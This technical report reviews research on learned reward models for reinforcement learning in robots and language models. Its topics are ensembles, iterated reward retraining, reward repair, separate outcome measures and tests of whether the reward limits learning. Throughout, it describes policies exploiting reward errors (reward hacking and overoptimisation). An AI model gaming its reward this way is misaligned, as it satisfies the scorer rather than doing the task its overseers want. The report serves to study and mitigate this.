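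Researchers disagree about how cautious the combined score should be. Taking the minimum worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did worse than the alternatives and that the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Caution may have helped more in the earlier study because its labels contained artificial mistakes. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes spreading the policy over behaviours that different plausible rewards favour, and reports that this was more robust to noisy judges than two pessimistic ensemble rules.

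### Retraining the reward model on recent behaviour

New labels can correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares, provided the policy shows the behaviour and the labeller recognises it as bad. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this process in a small language model. Their most reliable version repeats five steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
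2. A labeller picks the better answer in each pair. A larger reward model did this job in the experiment.
3. The engineer trains a new reward model on the labels from every round so far.
4. The engineer resets the policy to its starting point.
5. The policy trains on the new reward model for 6,000 PPO steps, and its answers supply the next round.

After one round, the true reward dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained.

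By the fourth round, the reward model had trained on four times as many comparisons as in the first, so part of the gain came from having more data. Recency also seems to have helped. When Wolf and colleagues trained the fourth reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, it still avoided the collapse, although using all the comparisons worked better.

They also tested ensembles of the reward models from successive rounds, with the same number of new labels per round. For small reward models, averaging the ensemble's scores was no better than using the latest model alone. For larger ones, using either the average or the minimum score came close to the results of training on all the labels.

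Between updates, the policy can move beyond the answers that the latest reward model has learned to judge. In every round, the gap between the learned and true rewards grew again at high divergence, fastest in the first round. Resetting the policy therefore mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, the policy did not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had become less varied, which left further training few different answers to learn from.

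An engineer can also use new labels to correct a hand-written reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original reward r̂ and learn a correction g. In each round, a labeller compares attempts by the current policy with attempts by a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Writing g(τ) for the total correction to attempt τ, the training loss is

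$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r + g) + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

The first term fits the comparisons, as in ordinary preference learning. The second discourages changes to the reward for pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, the third term favours lowering the score of the worse attempt over raising the score of the better one. This helps correct rewards that are too high, which are the errors a policy tends to exploit. The weights on the second and third terms shrink over time, so later labels can override both terms.

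Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, epidemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world. They compared it with alternatives that included learning a reward from scratch, correcting the reward with the ordinary preference loss, and keeping the policy close to the reference. The methods that learned from comparisons had the same labelling budget. After two updates, the new method clearly outperformed the alternatives on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic control. Some of the other methods got better and then worse as labels accumulated, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy. An engineer without access to the true reward would not know which update to keep.

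The repaired rewards could also train new policies from scratch. But on the insulin task, training for longer than the method did between updates eventually made the policy worse. The labels came from the simulators' true rewards, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with inconsistent human labels.

### Measuring outcomes separately

An independent measure of success can show when to stop training or update the reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions with rewards based on written marking criteria. Its independent score on a harder set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score it was trained to raise climbed to 72%. *EvalStop* (2026) automates stopping for computing services that run many training jobs, ending a job when outcome evaluations show that its performance has peaked. A scheduler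 that relied on training loss or the learned reward would give the same job more computing time.

The measure's errors also have to be independent of the reward's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the rewards and a language model that had not seen those comparisons. Judging with the language model revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

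For robots, Luo and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes separately from the reward throughout training. The labels need to record what went wrong as well as whether the task succeeded, since success also rose in the drawer experiment. The samples also need to be large. If wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 25%, as in the first drawer study, a person would have to label about 200 attempts by the starting policy and 200 at a later checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Checking the starting policy and four checkpoints would take about 1,000 labels, compared with the 5,040 attempts in one training run.

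An engineer can also train on such labels directly. The success classifier in the KL comparison raised success by 15.9 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.1 points on its own, so multiplying its output by Robometer's score added nothing measurable. But a classifier that supplies the reward is no longer an independent check, and the policy can exploit its errors too. Finding those errors requires labels that weren't used to train the classifier.

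## How often is the reward what limits learning?

All these safeguards assume that the reward limits policy learning, and many robotics researchers think it usually does. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) attributes the limited large-scale use of reinforcement learning on robots to a lack of general reward models, and Lee and colleagues call reward modelling a key bottleneck for real-world training.

Part of the problem is the labour of labelling outcomes. *TOPReward* points out that RL-100 and π*₀.₆, two recent systems that train policies on real robots, depend on people to do this. In the robot experiments by Lee and colleagues, training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so a person had to judge at least 86 attempts for each task. A reward model that only matched this person's judgments would save that labour but wouldn't improve the policy. The stronger claim is that errors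 in learned rewards keep policies from improving.

### Replacing the reward

The direct test of the stronger claim is to train the policy twice from the same starting point, once on the learned reward and once on the ground-truth reward, with the same algorithm, settings and amount of training. If J_L is the true success rate after training on the learned reward and J_G is the rate after training on the ground-truth reward, then J_G − J_L is how much the learned reward's errors lower the success rate in that set-up. Any failures that remain under the ground-truth reward have another cause.

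Lee and colleagues ran this test on the two real-robot tasks described earlier, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. A person supplied the ground-truth reward, 1 for each success and 0 otherwise. The resulting policies succeeded in 75% of attempts with the monkey and 90% with the drawer. Policies trained on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had succeeded in only 10% and 45%, so the reward was the main limit on these tasks when that model supplied it.

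The Gemini model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel. This may help explain why the monkey task went so badly, since a policy can get the top score without releasing the monkey. When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the videos it had misjudged, it named the objects correctly but reported events that had not happened, such as the gripper dragging the box by its handle.

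The larger RoboReward came closer to the human labels, with 50% on the monkey and 80% on the drawer. The remaining gaps of 25 and 10 points are less certain, because with 20 attempts per policy, two equally good policies would differ by 25 points or more about 14% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also base their argument on a benchmark in which 22 vision-language models scored 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. RoboReward had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.67, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69 and GPT-5 at 0.81. Four of the models had errors above 1.2, the error from always answering 3. Accuracy varied widely between the 23 sets of recordings. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.21 to 1.37, and RoboReward's from 0.10 to 1.39.

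Newer models still make serious mistakes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones were good at choosing between finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gave its highest score to the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. But no model reliably detected setbacks, where a robot lost progress. When given a whole video, GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance between missed setbacks and false alarms, but it detected only 24% of the setbacks.

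A benchmark can show that reward models make mistakes, but not how much those mistakes reduce a policy's success, which, as Liang, Lin and colleagues point out, also depends on where the policy started, how it explored and how well the algorithm optimised it. Experiments that change only the reward are more informative. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports that its reward model raised policy success under the same training budgets, on 40 simulated tasks and six real ones. In the causal-confusion experiments by Tien and colleagues, policies for Reacher and Itch Scratching rarely succeeded with the learned reward but often did with the ground-truth reward, so the learned reward was almost the only thing limiting learning in those two tasks.

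### When a correct reward changes little

In other experiments, even the ground-truth reward helped only a little. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, started with a version of the robot policy π₀.₅ that had been trained on demonstrations and succeeded in 55.6% of attempts in the ManiSkill3 simulator. They then trained it with PPO in separate runs, each with a different reward and lasting 30 rounds, or about 768,000 simulator steps. Their best learned reward, which scores progress from 0 to 1, raised success to 58.9%, and the simulator's ground-truth reward raised it to 60.7%.

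Replacing the learned reward with a perfect one would therefore have raised the success rate by about 1.8 points, and 39% of attempts would still have failed. Even that gain may be noise, because Wu and colleagues trained one policy per reward, and each policy's success rate typically varied by about two points between evaluations.

The table compares these results with those of Lee and colleagues. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

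| Task and learned reward | Success before training | Success with learned reward | Success with correct reward | Lost to reward errors | Failures left under correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy monkey, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 65 | 25 |
| Toy monkey, RoboReward | 5 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Drawer, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 10 |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 10 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
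| ManiSkill3, TOPReward | 55.6 | 51.1 | 60.7 | 9.6 | 39.3 |
| ManiSkill3, Wu and colleagues | 55.6 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 1.8 | 39.3 |

On the real robot, correcting RoboReward's errors would have removed half of the remaining failures on each task. On ManiSkill3, correcting the errors of the best learned reward would have removed only about 4% of the remaining failures. Poor rewards could still do damage there, since training on TOPReward's or RoboReward's scores left the policy worse than it started. The policy reached 53.4% with RoboReward and 57.4% with Robometer.

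The best learned reward on ManiSkill3 was not especially accurate on held-out recordings. Its average error against labels based on elapsed time was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always answering 0.5 would give 0.27 if the eleven possible labels were equally common. It was better at judging the simulated attempts, where it separated good from bad moments with an AUROC of 0.87 before the extra training. That was enough to achieve about two thirds of the gain from the simulator's reward.

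Wu and colleagues do not explain why the simulator's reward helped so little. Thirty rounds may have been too few, or the starting policy may have lacked some of the necessary movements. The same uncertainty applies to the language-model results that levelled off under PPO across nine reward models of different accuracy. Without a run on a correct reward, it is hard to know whether the reward models or something else limited those results.

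### A correct reward can be a poor teacher

The substitution test can also miss a reward problem, because a correct reward may vary too little for the policy to learn from it. In the ReWiND experiments, an engineer who replaced the scores with only the correct success signal would have seen performance collapse and might have concluded that the scores could not be improved. A fairer test would also include a correct reward for partial progress.

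The human labels in the experiment by Lee and colleagues had only two levels, while the reward models used five. Human scores from 1 to 5 for every attempt might have produced an even better policy, so a correct reward might achieve more than 75% and 90%.

Success rates can also understate the harm from a misspecified reward. In the *CriticHack* drawer task, the completion reward raised success by only four points more than Robometer did, but it avoided most of the extra wrong-drawer failures.

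### What the starting policy contributes

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with ReWiND suggest that the policy, rather than the reward, was often what limited learning. On the two-armed robot, they trained the reward model on five demonstrations per task but gave the policy ten, because they found policy learning to be the bottleneck. They also observed that a policy's success on a new task before any practice strongly indicated how well it would learn that task. They give no figures for this, so it is unclear how strong the relationship was or whether it would hold with another reward.

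ReWiND's reward also failed to help policies that confidently performed the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues blame the KL penalty in their training method and the time it takes to unlearn a habit. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how strong the penalty's effect can be. Suppose a robot does the wrong task in 999 of 1,000 attempts and the right one in the remaining attempt, and a perfect reward scores the right task higher by 1. With a penalty weight of 0.25, the best policy multiplies the odds of the right task by about 55 but still does it in only 5% of attempts. A larger reward for success or a weaker penalty would help here, but a better reward model would not, because the ranking is already perfect.

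The simulated results provide little evidence of how often the starting policy limits learning. Zhang and colleagues chose the eight tasks for policy training because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them, which excluded the tasks where it was most likely to limit learning. On tasks the policy could begin to do, the choice of reward made a large difference, as the gap between ReWiND and Video-Language Critic shows.

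Zhang and colleagues expect stronger starting policies to learn faster, whatever the reward. Their own policy was a fairly simple network that they trained from scratch for each robot. Large pretrained policies would probably start out better, but updating them during practice takes a lot of computing and robot time.

### Three causes of the same flat curve

Suppose a robot's success rate stays at 20% throughout training. This could happen for any of these reasons:

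- **The reward:** the robot makes good attempts, but the scores do not favour them.
- **Starting ability and exploration:** the robot makes too few good attempts for any reward to reinforce.
- **The training algorithm:** good attempts occur and score well, but the updates do not make the policy repeat them.

The substitution test isolates the first cause. Separating the other two requires a look at the attempts made during the ground-truth run. Let J_E be the average true return of the best of these attempts, and J_* the highest return that any policy could achieve. The total shortfall then splits into three parts:

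$$J_* - J_L = \underbrace{(J_* - J_E)}_{\text{exploration}} + \underbrace{(J_E - J_G)}_{\text{algorithm}} + \underbrace{(J_G - J_L)}_{\text{reward}}$$

The gap between the best behaviour an agent finds and the policy it learns can be large. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) measured this gap for PPO and for DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action. The tasks were mostly video games with the game score as the reward, so errors in a learned reward could not have caused the gap. The best 5% of the agents' attempts scored two to three times as high as the policies they eventually learned. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is known for being hard to explore, the policy's average score stayed near zero although the agent regularly did much better. Adding a reward for visiting unfamiliar situations raised scores but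 widened the gap, because the agents found more good behaviour than they learned to repeat.

This measure exaggerates the algorithm's share when luck affects the outcome. If a robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts, its best 5% are all successes, even if no algorithm could have learned more from those attempts. Berseth therefore also tested games without randomness, where replaying the best sequence of moves reproduces its score, and still found a gap. In a simplified version of Breakout, though, part of the gap came from the random moves DQN makes to explore, not from a failure to learn. Without those moves, the policy came close to its best 5%.

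An engineer can also remove exploration from the comparison by scoring the same attempts with different reward models. Wu and colleagues did this on real robots, recording 60 attempts per task by the starting policy. They scored the attempts with their progress model and, separately, with Qwen3-VL, the model they had built it from. They then trained the policy to imitate the high-scoring attempts and tested it 60 times.

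| Task | Starting policy | Attempts chosen by Qwen3-VL | Attempts chosen by Wu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

In the drawer task, the choice of reward model changed the result by 43 points, even though both models scored the same recordings. The tissue task shows that a low starting success rate need not limit the final one. The policy initially succeeded only 8% of the time, but its own attempts contained enough good behaviour for it to reach about 90% with either model. Human labels for the same recordings would have shown how much better the policy could do if the recordings were selected correctly.

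### The limit can move

The cost of a reward error depends on the policy and the amount of training. In the drawer example from the start of this report, ten updates on the reward model with one wrong entry give 12% success, and ten on the ground truth give over 99.9%, so the error costs 88 points. Suppose instead that the starting policy opens the middle drawer only once in a million attempts and opens nothing correspondingly more often. Ten updates on the ground truth then raise success to just 2%, so the same error costs at most 2 points. After twenty updates, the ground truth gives 99.8% and the error costs nearly all of that. (The example uses exact probabilities. A real robot would need about a million attempts to see the drawer open even once.)

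A small gain from using the ground-truth reward therefore means that something else currently limits learning more, and the learned reward may still be poor. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that the harder training optimises a reward, the more accurate that reward needs to be. If so, reward errors should matter more as starting policies and algorithms improve.

### Finding the limit

These results suggest a procedure for an engineer whose policy is not improving:

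1. Run the starting policy 100 times and label the outcomes. If it never succeeds, its true success rate is probably below 3%. More demonstrations or an easier version of the task will then probably help more than a better reward model.
2. Train the policy again from the same start with correct success labels, changing nothing else. If it does clearly better than with the learned reward, the reward is a limit.
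3. If it does no better, add correct credit for partial progress. An improvement at this point means that the success labels were accurate but uninformative.
4. If that doesn't help either, examine the attempts made during these runs. Few successes point to exploration. Many successes that the policy does not learn to repeat point to the algorithm.
5. To check the algorithm, train a copy of the starting policy to imitate the successful attempts. If the copy does much better, the network was able to learn the behaviour and the reinforcement learning failed to teach it.

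After fixing one limit, the engineer should repeat the second step, because the reward may have become the new one.

The comparisons need more attempts than most robot studies use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 75% success at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer needs about 58 attempts per policy. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90% takes about 200 attempts per policy. Each reward also needs several training runs, since a single run may go well or badly by chance.
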